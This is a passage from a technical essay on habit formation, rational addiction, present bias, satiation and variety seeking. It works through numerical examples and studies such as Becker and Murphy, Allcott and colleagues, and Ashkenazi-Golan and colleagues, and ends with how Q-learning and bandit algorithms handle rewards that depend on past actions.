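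In the example, a myopic agent is greedy, meaning that it always takes the action with the higher immediate reward. If A's share is s, then A gives a reward of 1 + s and B gives 1.2 + (1 − s), so the agent chooses A whenever s is above 0.6. Choosing A raises s, so the agent keeps choosing A. When s is below 0.6, it chooses B, which lowers s, so it keeps choosing B. A greedy agent settled on A receives 2 at each step and would receive only 1.2 on first switching to B, so it never switches, although B would eventually give 2.2.

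The myopic agent loses a good deal of reward, but it isn't time-inconsistent. It gives no weight to the future, which is exponential discounting with δ = 0, and it has no plan to abandon. A myopic consumer who made plans assuming that their tastes wouldn't change would have full projection bias.

The habits a myopic consumer settles into may be a poor guide to their long-run interests. The greedy agent, for example, ends up with A or B depending on where it started, so its final choice is weak evidence of which action would serve it better. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker conjectured that a "long-run utility function" would describe a consumer's settled behaviour, as if the consumer had been maximizing it all along. Pollak's *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* gives a counterexample and shows that, in a linear model of habit, such a function exists only under special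 conditions.

### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy give the consumer foresight. Their rational addict's reward function is fixed and depends on present consumption and the habit stock, and the addict discounts future reward at a constant rate. The addict knows how consumption affects the stock and chooses the lifetime path of spending that gives the highest total discounted reward. When deciding whether to buy a cigarette, the addict therefore considers its future effects on health, earnings and craving as well as its price in the shop.

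The rational addict is time-consistent because these assumptions satisfy all four premises for consistency. Becker and Murphy use "rational" to mean only time-consistent. Their addict can care very little about the future and can regret the events that led to the addiction.

For a patient agent settled on A, switching to B brings an extra 0.2 a step for ever, minus the temporary cost of not yet having a habit of B. Its total gain from switching is

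0.2/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − 0.8δ)

This is positive if δ exceeds about 0.952. A less patient agent stays with A and is equally consistent. If the agent hasn't fully settled, its choice depends on both its patience and its history.

| Discount factor δ | The agent stays with A if A's share is above |
|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.97 | No share is high enough |

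These thresholds correspond to what Becker and Murphy call an unstable steady state. A steady state is a level of consumption that keeps the stock constant, and it is unstable if a small disturbance grows rather than dying away. A consumer just above an unstable steady state consumes more and more, perhaps until reaching a stable one, while a consumer just below it drifts towards abstaining. Becker and Murphy argue that this explains why people tend to use cigarettes and cocaine either heavily or not at all. Consumption of alcohol, which is not addictive for many people, varies more smoothly.

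A temporary event can therefore have a permanent effect. An agent with δ = 0.9 and equal shares of A and B would normally choose B. If B is unavailable for three steps, A's share rises to 0.74 and the agent then returns to B, but after four steps the share reaches 0.80 and the agent stays with A permanently. Becker and Murphy offer the same explanation for soldiers who became addicted to heroin under the stress of the Vietnam War and stayed addicted at home, although they note that most veterans who had used drugs there stopped when they returned.

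A rational addict can also behave in ways that look like broken plans. When past consumption has a strong enough effect, moderate use is never worthwhile. The best plan is to consume heavily just above a critical stock of past consumption and to stop at once just below it, so the addict quits "cold turkey". Someone unsure which method of quitting will work may try several and fail at most of them. Binges can also be part of a consistent plan if two stocks change at different speeds. In Becker and Murphy's example, eating increases both appetite, which grows and fades quickly, and body weight, which changes slowly and discourages eating. The person overeats until their weight has risen, diets until it falls, and then starts again, and they foresee this whole cycle when they make the plan.

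### Recognizing a habit from choices

Nobody can observe a habit stock directly, so Rozen (2010), in *Foundations of Intrinsic Habit Formation*, starts from choices and asks what conditions they must meet for a habit formula to describe them. In the formulas Rozen derives, the reward depends on consumption minus a habit level, which is a weighted sum of past consumption. The weights shrink by a constant proportion with each step into the past.

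Most theories of choice over time assume separability, meaning that a person's ranking of plans for next week does not depend on what they consume today. Habits violate this assumption. Rozen replaces it with a version that applies after the person is compensated with enough extra consumption to cancel the habit. Because the extra consumption also adds to the habit, Rozen calculates the compensation at each step from the original consumption history and all earlier compensation.

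Suppose the next habit level is half the present level plus 0.3 times present consumption. A person with a habit level of 10 needs 10 more units today than someone with no habit to get the same reward. Tomorrow the person needs 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 8 extra units, and the next day 6.4, so the extra consumption shrinks towards zero. Rozen calls this weaning. If the 0.3 were 0.5, the person would always need 10 extra units, because the extra consumption would renew the habit as fast as it faded. Rozen therefore distinguishes habits that respond to weaning from habits that persist.

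All of these formulas are dynamically consistent, so a person can satisfy Rozen's axioms, have a habit that never fades, and still carry out every plan.

### Habit with present bias

In 2001 the economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi kept Becker and Murphy's habit stock but used β–δ weights to give the addict present bias. Their addict still looks ahead and understands the habit, so of the four premises only exponential discounting fails.

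With δ = 0.97 and no present bias, an agent settled on A that switches to B loses 0.8 now and gains 3.00 later, a net gain of 2.20. If β = 0.7, the loss still counts in full but the later gain shrinks to 2.10, so switching now is worth about 1.30. If the agent instead plans to switch at the next step, the loss and the gain both lie in the future, so β reduces both.

| Plan | Value compared with never switching |
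|---|---|
| Switch now | 1.30 |
| Switch at the next step | 1.50 |
| Switch in two steps | 1.45 |
| Never switch | 0 |

A naive agent decides to switch at the next step. When that step arrives, A's share is still 1, so the agent faces the same table and makes the same decision. It postpones for ever and ends up with the result it ranks lowest. The agent predicts perfectly how its habit would change after a switch, and its only mistake is to expect its next self to make the switch it has just put off.

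Even a weak bias can make the agent postpone switching forever. Without β, waiting one step leaves it only 0.07 worse off, so any β below about 0.92 is enough. If β is below about 0.27, the agent values switching now even less than never switching, but it still plans to switch at the next step, because β shrinks that plan's losses and gains equally and so can't make its value negative.

The agent's habit determines whether it falls into this trap. Choosing B lowers the agent's reward at the present step by 2s − 1.2, where s is A's share, and the agent values the later benefit of switching now rather than one step later at 0.61. It therefore switches immediately if s is below about 0.90 and postpones if s is higher. An agent that starts with equal shares and has no access to B for seven steps will switch as soon as it can. After eight steps without B, it will plan to switch but never do it.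 With the same δ and no present bias, it would switch from any starting point.

In Becker and Murphy's model, a tax on an addictive good can only harm the addict, though it may still benefit other people. In Gruber and Kőszegi's, it can help the addict too. If the government charges 0.2 each time an agent chooses A, a naive agent with β = 0.7 finds switching now just better than waiting. It switches to B, never pays the tax, and gains something it wanted all along. A consistent agent with δ = 0.9 also switches, but its discounted total falls from the 20 it would have earned from A without the tax to 18.4 from B. Both agents chose A before the tax, so whether the tax helps can't be judged from that choice without knowing the reason for it.

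### Whether people foresee their habits

Responses to news about future prices distinguish rational addicts from myopic ones. If smokers learn that cigarette prices will rise next year, a rational smoker starts cutting down now, since a smaller habit will make it easier to smoke less later. A myopic smoker waits until the price changes. Allcott and colleagues ran a version of this test on phone use, where they could measure consumption directly and announce the price change themselves.

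About 2,000 American adults with Android phones were recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in the spring of 2020. They installed an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day at the start. The main analysis includes the 1,933 people who completed the study.

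Allcott and colleagues offered a random quarter of participants a bonus for using these apps less over three weeks. It paid $50 for each hour by which a person reduced their average daily use below a personal benchmark, up to $150, which comes to $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps. Participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it began, and text messages reminded them that reductions before the start date would earn nothing.

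| Period | Effect of the bonus on daily use |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before it began | −5 minutes |
| Three weeks while it applied | −56 minutes |
| First three weeks afterwards | −19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | −12 minutes |

The reductions after the bonus ended suggest that using the apps is habit-forming. Before the bonus began, participants expected it to reduce their use by 52 minutes a day and expected part of the reduction to last. If anything, they overestimated how long it would last.

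But participants hardly acted on what they knew. Given the strength of the habit, Allcott and colleagues calculate that fully forward-looking participants would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day before the bonus began. The actual cut in the second half of the waiting period was 2 minutes, or 12 per cent of the prediction, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers exclude the first half because the small drop there may have come from chance or from excitement about the announcement, whereas forward-looking participants would have made their largest cuts just before the payments started. The 5-minute cut over the whole period was also well below the predicted 16.

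Allcott and colleagues estimate α in the projection-bias formula at about 0.90, where 1 would mean that people ignore their habits completely. Their participants predicted their future use well but then chose as though they hadn't, so better forecasts would probably not have changed much. This differs slightly from the bias Loewenstein and colleagues described, in which people predict their future tastes badly.

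The study also tested for self-control problems. A separate random group, 60 per cent of the participants, could set daily time limits on each app. The limits took effect the next day, and most of the group could not override them immediately. They were not paid to set limits, but 78 per cent set ones that would have restricted their earlier use and kept them until the end of the study. The limits reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants without limits or a bonus used the apps about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted, so they seem to have been partly naive about their self-control.

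Habit formation roughly doubles the effect of these lapses. Allcott and colleagues use the 24-minute reduction in the first three weeks to measure how much use temptation adds directly. By their estimates, a lasting one-minute fall in daily use shrinks the habit stock enough to reduce use by a further 0.49 minutes, then another 0.24, and so on. With this habit effect included, they estimate that temptation adds 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of the time people spent on the apps.

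This last figure depends more on the model than the measured effects do, because it assumes linear demand and a constant rate of habit decay, and extrapolates from a 12-week experiment to permanent behaviour. The participants were volunteers during the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, when most were using their phones more than usual. The gap between what people predicted and what they did depends less on these assumptions, although the 16-minute benchmark still comes from the model.

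### Fitting the data and describing the choice

Critics of rational addiction object that it can fit sales and price data without describing how people decide to smoke, since few smokers plan a lifetime of cigarettes. Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, propose a theory in which mechanisms such as attention affect behaviour independently of preferences. If they are right, a person may take a drug because a cue in their surroundings triggered the habit, and the choice would then be poor evidence of what the person wants. One can always find a reward function that makes such choices look optimal, but it would not represent the person's own preferences.

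Becker and Murphy reply that the theory makes predictions that a mere relabelling of behaviour would not, above all that people will respond to future costs. They point to an estimate that cigarette consumption per person was 34 per cent lower eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking, in 1964. Smoking also fell by more than a third among men in their early twenties, for whom most of the harm lay decades away. There is also some support from biology. In *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, Smith and Tasnádi (2003) work out conditions under which forming a habit is the best strategy for an animal, and argue that adjacent complementarity is realistic, based on research into how opiates act on the mammalian brain.

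This is a good defence of the habit stock and of the claim that addicts care about the future at all. It is a weaker defence of consistency, because a smoker with β = 0.7 would also care about lung cancer and respond to the Surgeon General. Allcott and colleagues make a similar point about earlier price studies, which could reject complete myopia but not rule out a large projection bias. Smith and Tasnádi find that the biology also supports a role for cues, attention and self-control, which Becker and Murphy leave out.

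The theories differ most clearly on commitment. Becker and Murphy compare heavy smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't: both will act once the benefits sufficiently outweigh the drawbacks. That may explain why people fail to quit, but not why they pay to restrict themselves. In the phone experiment, participants who had the time limits would give up $4.20 on average to keep them for three more weeks, whereas a rational addict would give up nothing. About 42 per cent of these participants wouldn't pay anything. Some of them may be the consistent planners Becker and Murphy describe, but a naive person who expects no trouble tomorrow would also refuse to pay.

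## Variety seeking: rewards that fall with repetition

Unlike habit, which makes an action more rewarding with repetition, satiation makes it less rewarding. An agent with satiating rewards therefore has a reason to vary what it does, even if it likes one action far better than the others.

### A reward that depends on frequency

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues study an agent that chooses one of a finite set of actions at every step, for ever. Each action a has a fixed basic payoff u(a), and after the history h it gives the stage reward

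r(h, a) = (1 − γφ(a | h)) u(a)

Here φ(a | h) is the share of past choices that were a, and γ ∈ (0, 1] is the strength of fatigue. At γ = 1, an action the agent has taken on every step so far yields nothing, and one it has never taken yields its full basic payoff. The agent knows all of this from the start.

The paper's main example has two actions, a poor one with a basic payoff of 1 and a good one with a basic payoff of 10. If γ = 1 and the agent has chosen each equally often in the past, their payoffs fall to 0.5 and 5.

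### Why greedy choice overuses the good action

With γ = 1, a greedy agent takes the good action first and gets a reward of 10. Repeating it would give a reward of 0, because the good action makes up the whole history, so the agent takes the poor one. It then takes the good action nine times in a row, until the two actions would each give 0.91.

From then on the two payoffs stay roughly level, because the agent wears down whichever is higher by taking it. In the long run, any two actions a and b that a greedy agent keeps using must satisfy

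(1 − γf_a)u(a) = (1 − γf_b)u(b)

where f_a and f_b are their long-run shares. In the example, this gives the good action a share of 10/11 and the agent an average reward of 10/11, or about 0.91.

An agent that could fix its shares in advance would maximize the sum of f(1 − γf)u over all actions. Setting the derivatives equal gives

(1 − 2γf_a)u(a) = (1 − 2γf_b)u(b)

In the example, if the agent takes the good action a fraction f of the time, its average reward is 11f(1 − f). This is highest when f is a half, where it equals 2.75, three times what the greedy agent gets.

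The two conditions differ only by the factor of 2. One more use of an action earns (1 − γf)u at that step, but it also raises the action's share, which lowers the reward at the other steps where the agent takes it by a total of γfu. The greedy agent ignores this loss. A driver joining a busy road similarly counts their own delay but ignores the delay they cause to others, although here the loss falls on the same agent at other steps. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, describe the same mistake in people as narrow bracketing, which means making each choice without considering how it affects later ones.

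The greedy agent does worst, relative to the best fixed shares, when fatigue is strong.

| Fatigue γ | Greedy: share of the poor action | Greedy: average reward | Best fixed share of the poor action | Best average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.32 | 3.81 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 3.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 2.75 |

At γ = 0.9, the greedy agent still takes the good action every time, although repetition has reduced its payoff to no more than that of an unused poor action. The best plan starts using the poor action at γ = 0.45. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that, for any number of actions, stronger fatigue shifts the best plan's choices towards the poorer actions. With two actions and γ = 1, the best plan uses each action equally often whatever their basic payoffs, even if these are 1 and 1,000.

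### Saving the good action for later

An agent can vary the share of the time it takes each action. Suppose it takes the poor action, the good one and the poor one, then the good action three times, the poor one six times, the good one twelve times, and so on. Starting with the run of three, each block is as long as the whole history before it, so the good action's share keeps swinging between a third and two thirds.

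With γ = 1, each action yields on average (2/3)ln 2, or about 46 per cent, of its basic payoff during its own blocks, so the good action averages about 4.6 and the poor one about 0.46. At the end of a good block, two thirds of all steps so far have gone to the good action, and the average reward since the start is about 3.23. At the end of a poor block, only a third have, and the average is about 1.85. The average keeps alternating between these two levels forever.

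The peaks are above 2.75 because fatigue depends on an action's share of the history, and each past use makes up a smaller share as the history gets longer. The agent therefore does better by taking the poor action early and the good one late. If only the average over the first 1,000 steps mattered, the agent could take the poor action 368 times, for almost no reward, and then the good one 632 times. The good action's reward would fall from 10 to 3.68 by the end, and the average over all 1,000 steps would also be 3.68. But the good action's fatigue would then be high, and the agent would need an even longer run of the poor action before it could do this again.

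### How well any plan can do

An average reward may never settle on one value, so Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues score plans in several ways. One is the lowest long-run average, which is 1.85 for the blocks. No plan scores higher than the best fixed shares on this measure, so an agent can't keep its average above 2.75 by any lasting margin.

Their proof supposes that some plan could. It divides the plan's history into blocks, each short compared with everything before it, so that the shares hardly change within a block. An agent that used each action in proportion to its past share would average at most 2.75 in the block. To do better, it has to favour well-rested actions, which uses up their rest. The proof measures the rest available as the sum of (1 − γφ(a))²u(a) over the actions. In the example, this sum is 4.56 when the good action's share is a third and 1.56 when it is two thirds. The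 sum can't fall below zero, so the agent can't keep using up rest for ever, and it earns less while rebuilding it.

The second score, the highest long-run average, is the highest level to which the average keeps returning. It is 3.23 for the blocks. By this standard, some plan beats the best fixed shares whenever those shares include two actions with different basic payoffs. The proof starts from the best fixed shares and a distant date. Repeatedly swapping a use of the good action with a later use of the poor one raises the total reward up to that date. In the example, the gain from an early swap is proportional to 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. Enough swaps raise the average by at least some fixed amount, however distant the date. If all the actions in use have the same basic payoff, no rearrangement helps.

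An agent would need an unusual reason to care about this second score, since it doesn't account for the long stretches at 1.85. The lowest average is a better guide for an agent that doesn't know when the run will end.

### Fading memory and patience

In the model so far, a pizza eaten ten years ago counts as much as one eaten last night. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also consider a fading memory, in which older actions count less. After a long history, an action's share then changes as in the habit example, with persistence q, except that a higher share now lowers the reward.

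Their third result is for an agent with this kind of memory that discounts exponentially. If q is close to 1, and δ is close enough to 1 for that q, the agent's best plan earns barely more per step than the best fixed shares do under full memory. In the abstract of their 2024 draft, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues gave this result without saying that the discount factor must be sufficiently high. They added that condition to the abstract when they published the paper in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2025.

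An agent gains from variety only if it looks further ahead than it remembers. Suppose its memory never fades and δ = 0.99, so that it cares mainly about the next few hundred steps. After a million steps, a few hundred more can hardly change any action's share. Resting the good action would bring almost no benefit within that time, so the agent takes whichever action gives the higher immediate reward. Its shares drift towards those of a greedy agent, and its average reward falls towards 0.91, even though it plans ahead, predicts its tastes perfectly and never breaks a plan.

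The order of actions also matters when memory fades quickly. At q = 0.8 and γ = 1, an agent that strictly alternates takes each action when that action's share is lowest, about 0.44 rather than 0.5, and earns an average reward of 3.06. As q approaches 1, this advantage disappears and the average falls to 2.75.

### Whether a taste for variety is time-inconsistent

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues list "time-inconsistent preferences" as a keyword of their paper. This is accurate if it refers to preference drift, since the poor action yields a higher reward after a long run of the good one. But a planner who discounts exponentially and uses real-time-reward evaluation keeps to its plan, as does the diner who tires of pizza.

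The two long-run averages also produce no reversals, although neither is a discounted sum. The rewards from any finite number of steps do not affect a long-run average, so the agent ranks the continuations of a plan the same way before and after those steps. For the same reason, the agent has no particular motive to start a good plan today rather than tomorrow.

Real inconsistency can arise if the agent has present bias. A planner that divides its choices equally takes a reward of 0.5 instead of 5 on every other step. With a slowly fading memory and δ close to 1, replacing the poor action with the good one once more gains 4.5 now and loses about 4.5 in total over many later steps, so the planner gains nothing by deviating. An agent with β = 0.7 counts the loss as only 3.15. If it is naive, it takes the good action again today and plans to rest it from tomorrow, then does the same tomorrow.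 It stops only when repetition has lowered the good action's reward enough that the immediate gain no longer exceeds the discounted loss.

### An agent that never stops waiting

A rolling horizon can have a more extreme effect. Suppose an agent can either act or wait at each step. Acting gives a reward equal to the square of the number of steps since the agent last acted, and waiting gives none. The agent always plans three steps ahead, adds up the rewards without discounting, and predicts them all correctly.

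If the agent has just taken the action, taking it again at each of the next three steps gives a total reward of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Taking it, waiting and taking it again gives 1 + 4 = 5, as does waiting once and then taking it twice. Waiting twice and then taking it gives 9, so the agent plans to do that. It waits one step and plans again.

| Reward for taking the action now | "Wait, wait, take" | Best other plan |
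|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 |
| 9 | 25 | 17 |
| 16 | 36 | 26 |

At the third step, the agent had planned to collect 9, but it can now get 25 by waiting twice more. In general, if the last use was n steps ago, "wait, wait, take" gives (n + 2)², and the best alternative gives (n + 1)² + 1, which is always less. The agent therefore never takes the action and earns nothing, although it could have earned 1 at every step.

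Lattimore and Hutter's agent that looks two steps ahead fell into the same kind of trap, although it was waiting for a single reward and this agent can collect a reward as often as it likes. The moving horizon causes the problem in both cases. An agent with a fixed end date three steps away would wait twice, take the action and get 9. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 takes the action every 15 steps and has no reason to change that schedule.

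Endless waiting also requires a reward that keeps accelerating. If the reward grew in proportion to the wait, every plan that ended with taking the action would score the same, and the agent would have no reason to prefer waiting. If the reward grew as the square of the wait but stopped at 25, the agent would still revise its plan twice, but after five steps it would gain nothing from more rest and would take the action. It would then earn 25 every five steps, the best possible cycle in this case and much better than its original plan of taking 9 after three.

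### Models in which rest restores the reward

Most rewards that recover with rest do have such a limit. In Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues' model with full memory, an action's reward recovers only as rest lowers the action's share of the agent's history, so recovery slows as the history grows. If the agent has taken an action on 10 of 20 steps, a rest of 100 steps reduces its share from 50 to 8 per cent. If the agent has taken it on 500 of 1,000 steps, the same rest reduces the share only to 45 per cent.

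In Baucells and Sarin's satiation model, recovery doesn't slow down in this way. The agent has a satiation level y, which starts at zero. Consuming an amount x gives the reward v(y + x) − v(y), where v is a function that rises ever more slowly. The level then becomes q(y + x), which is the same updating rule as for Allcott and colleagues' habit stock. If v is the square root and q = 0.5, one unit gives a reward of 1 the first time. A second unit gives 0.52 at the next step, 0.62 if the agent skips a step first, and 0.71 if it skips two. As the gap gets longer, the reward returns to 1 and past consumption no longer matters. Baucells and Sarin point out in *Satiation in Discounted Utility* that their model therefore coincides with ordinary discounting over long enough intervals.

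The satiation model also gives sensible results over very short intervals. Two slices of cake eaten a few seconds apart should give about the same enjoyment as two eaten at once, and in this model they do, because the satiation level y has no time to fade. Ordinary discounted utility fails this test because it values the second slice as if the first had not been eaten. Habit models also fail it.

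Baucells and Sarin then add a habit level S, a running average of the agent's past consumption. The agent compares its current consumption x with S and gets the reward v(y + x − S) − v(y). Only consumption above S adds to satiation, so habit affects how quickly the agent satiates. Someone used to classical music can listen all day without tiring of it, while a beginner may tire of it after an hour. Baucells and Sarin expect satiation to dominate over short periods and habit over long ones. For example, a diner may want a different dish each night while gradually getting used to more expensive restaurants.

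The best consumption plan depends on the model. With satiation alone, the agent should consume more at the beginning and end of a fixed period. With habit alone, consumption should rise steadily, so that it stays ahead of what the agent is used to. When the model combines satiation and habit, the best path also generally rises, and if the agent can have only one of two goods at a time, the best pattern includes both variety and habit. *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habit Formation* (Baucells and Sarin, 2010) presents this trade-off between variety and habit as the combined model's distinctive feature.

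In 2013, He, Dyer and Butler worked out axioms for satiation and habit models of this kind. Like Baucells and Sarin's, these models mainly concern how much of a good someone consumes. Puig's *Taste for Variety* (2022) models choices between separate options, such as restaurants. Each time a consumer chooses an option, its reward shrinks by a constant factor. When the consumer doesn't choose it, the reward recovers at a separate rate until it reaches its original level.

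Puig objects that earlier models link the rate of satiation to the rate of recovery. In Baucells and Sarin's model, for example, q determines both how much satiation carries over to the next step and how long it lasts. But someone might tire of oysters quickly and take months to want them again, while tiring of chocolate slowly and recovering overnight. Whether the two rates are linked is an empirical question, and the answer affects how long an agent should wait before choosing each option again.

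Puig also applies the model to a monopolist who sells several products to consumers with a taste for variety. By choosing prices over time, the monopolist can lead even fully myopic consumers to follow the plan that creates the most total value. The monopolist takes the entire gain through those same prices, so the consumers don't benefit.

### What choices reveal about satiation

Observed choices often fit several of these explanations. Because of the factor of 2 in the condition for the best shares, a greedy agent with fatigue γ settles on the same shares as a planner with fatigue γ/2. An agent that takes the good action 10 times out of 11 could be greedy with γ = 1, earning 0.91 a step, or a planner with γ = 0.5, earning 5.05. An observer who knows the basic payoffs but sees only the long-run shares can't tell which it is.

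Announcing an end date could distinguish the planner from the greedy agent. The planner would use the poor action more at first and save the good one for the end, while the greedy agent would ignore the announcement. Allcott and colleagues used the same idea in their phone experiment when they announced a future bonus and looked for changes before the bonus began.

Satiation is also hard to distinguish from habit. Suppose someone consumed one unit at the previous step, and the satiation and habit levels are now both 0.5. If v is the square root function, Baucells and Sarin's models give the following rewards.

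| Model | Reward from one unit | Reward from two units | Value of the second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither effect | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| Habit only | 0.71 | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Satiation only | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Both | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

Habit raises the value of the second unit and satiation lowers it. When the habit and satiation levels are equal, these effects cancel, so someone with both makes the same choice at this step as someone with neither, despite enjoying it much less. Data from later steps can distinguish the two people, because habit and satiation change at different speeds.

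Switching between options doesn't prove satiation either. Puig describes brand-loyalty experiments from the 1960s in which people who chose repeatedly among unfamiliar products first tried everything and later alternated among a few favourites. Only the second stage suggests a taste for variety, since in the first they were still learning what they liked. Promotions and price changes also make shoppers switch. *A Variety of Effects* (Brown and Feinberg, 2004) discusses the more puzzling finding that people keep choosing items they like less than their favourite and seem to enjoy less. A model that inferred rewards from those choices would wrongly estimate that the favourite's reward had fallen.

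*Is variety the spice of life* (2011) reports that people also predict a stronger taste for variety than they show when they choose on the spot. It notes that a snack or a song may lose little or none of its appeal if enough time passes between uses. Someone who picks four different snacks for the next four weeks may therefore be allowing for satiation that will wear off between snacks. If they later want their favourite every week, they will abandon the plan because they mispredicted their tastes, as people with projection bias do.

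Some properties of satiation are easier to test. Dolgopolov, Karos and Lehrer (2026), in *History-dependent Preferences*, identify the axioms behind rewards that depend only on the frequency of past choices. Two of these axioms require that rewards stay the same if past choices are reordered or the whole history is repeated. An experimenter could test the axiom about order by giving two groups the same ten meals in different orders and then offering both the same menu. If the groups chose differently, that would be evidence against full memory and for a model with fading or recovery. A third axiom requires that the appeal of pizza depend only on how often the person has eaten it, not on what they ate on other nights. This axiom would fail if eating pasta also made people tire of pizza.

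Dolgopolov and colleagues' full theory, however, also compares options across histories, such as pizza after one week's meals with pasta after another's. Nobody faces that choice, because a person has only one history at a time. Puig avoids this problem by using money, which never satiates in his model, and asking how much a consumer would accept to give up a given option after each history. A consumer who plans ahead would accept less than tonight's pizza is worth, because skipping it makes pizza more enjoyable tomorrow. The exception is the last night, when there is no later meal to consider.

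## Reinforcement learning when the reward depends on past actions

The agents discussed so far knew how their choices affect their rewards, or at least had a definite belief about it. In reinforcement learning, a program starts without this knowledge and learns from the rewards it receives. Most standard methods assume that the reward depends only on the present state and action. If it also depends on past actions, these methods can produce wrong results even when the program's preferences are consistent over time.

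Q-learning is one of these methods. The program stores an estimated value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. When it takes a, receives the reward r and arrives in the state s′, it updates the stored value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + δ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate η lies between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The program usually takes the action with the highest stored value and occasionally tries one at random. If the reward function is fixed and the program explores enough, the stored values approach the true ones.

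### One stored value for several rewards

Suppose a program's rewards match the preferences of the diner who values pizza at 3 and pasta at 2 and loses 2 for repeating a dish. The program doesn't record last night's dinner, so it has one state and stores one value for each dish. For simplicity, let δ = 0 and η = 1, so that each stored value is the last reward from that dish. The stored values start at 3 for pizza and 2 for pasta, which are correct for a dish not eaten the night before, and the program never explores.

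| Night | Stored value of pizza | Stored value of pasta | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Pizza | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Pizza | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Pasta | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | Pasta | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | Pizza | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | Pizza | 1 |
| 7 onwards | 1 | 0 | Pizza | 1 |

On night 7, pasta would give a reward of 2, but its stored value is still 0, from a night when the program had also eaten pasta the night before. The program therefore eats pizza forever and gets 1 a night, although alternating between the two would give it 2.5 on average.

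With a lower learning rate, each stored value becomes an average over many nights, but that average depends on what the program does. If it chooses at random, pizza averages 2 and pasta 1, so pizza looks better. If it then eats pizza almost every night, pizza averages about 1 and an occasional pasta gives 2, so pasta looks better. If it eats pasta almost every night, pasta averages about 0 and an occasional pizza gives 3. Whichever dish the program favours, the other soon looks better, so the stored values have no stable target.

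If the state includes last night's dish, the program stores four values instead of two, and each has a fixed target. It then learns to alternate between the two dishes.

### Why learners drift towards greedy choice

When fatigue builds up slowly, a learner without memory may settle at the wrong point. In Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues' example, with basic payoffs of 10 and 1 and full fatigue, the learner takes the good action as long as that action's recent rewards are higher. It therefore ends up with the greedy shares and an average reward of 0.91, while an even split would give 2.75.

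Making the learner more patient by raising δ doesn't help. With only one state, the target for either action is its current reward plus δ max Q, and the second term is the same for both. The gap between the two stored values therefore ends up equal to the gap in current rewards, whatever δ is.

A learner could avoid this by comparing whole policies. If it tried several mixtures of the two actions for a long time each and kept the one with the highest average reward, it would find the even split. Q-learning misses the even split here because it credits each reward to the action just taken and ignores that action's effect on later rewards.

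Habits cause a similar problem. In the earlier example, an agent settled on action A gets 2 a step, while B gives 1.2 at first but eventually 2.2. A learner that picks B at random on one step in 20 would need to pick it eight times in a row before B gave more than 2, and the chance of that in any given eight steps is about 1 in 26 billion. Almost every trial therefore makes B look worse than A, even though random exploration normally helps a learner discover better actions. In effect, the learner has complete projection bias, because it treats the present rewards as permanent.

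### Bandits whose arms tire and recover

A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice between actions, or "arms", whose rewards the learner doesn't know. Researchers measure a learner's performance by its regret, or how much less reward it gets than some benchmark. The best single arm is a natural benchmark if the rewards are fixed, but if an arm's reward falls with use, the benchmark has to be the best sequence of arms, because each choice affects later rewards.

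In 2018, Robert Kleinberg and Nicole Immorlica introduced recharging bandits, in which an arm's expected reward rises with the time since the learner last used it, but at a slowing rate. Suppose one arm always gives 3, while another gives 3.2 if the learner used it on the previous step and 6 after a longer rest. A greedy learner uses the second arm every time and gets 3.2 a step, while alternating gives an average of 4.5. Kleinberg and Immorlica found an efficient planning method that gets as close as one likes to the reward of the best sequence when the arms' rewards are known. They then used it to build a learner whose average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

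Rebounding bandits, which Liu Leqi and colleagues introduced in 2021, give each arm a satiation level y. The expected reward is b − λy, where b is the arm's reward when fully rested and λ is the cost of each unit of satiation. After each step, the level becomes q(y + 1) if the learner used the arm and qy if it didn't, as in Baucells and Sarin's model. The greedy policy is optimal if all the arms are identical, since it takes them in turn. Otherwise the learner has to plan, which requires estimating q and λ.

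The learner can estimate q and λ by using one arm repeatedly. Suppose a rested arm gives rewards of 10, then 8, then 7, with no noise. The first drop is λq = 2 and the second is λq² = 1, so q is 0.5 and λ is 4. The learner can then predict that the reward will fall towards 6 if it keeps using the arm. It can also predict how much the reward will recover after a rest of any length. When rewards are noisy, the learner needs many such runs, so Leqi and colleagues' algorithm explores first, then estimates q and λ, and then plans.

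Recharging bandits can't represent satiation that builds up over several uses. On the second, third and fourth consecutive pizza nights, the last pizza was always one night ago, so the reward is the same each time. In 2022, Pierre Laforgue and colleagues proposed last-switch-dependent bandits, in which an arm's reward depends on how long ago the learner last switched to it or away from it. The fourth pizza in a row can now be worse than the second. But once the learner switches away, the arm's reward depends only on the length of the break, so pizza after five days off gives the same reward whether the learner had it once before the break or twenty times in a row. Finding the best sequence in this model is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Laforgue and colleagues' learner therefore plans in blocks of limited length. Longer blocks allow better plans, but the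 learner needs more data to estimate their rewards.

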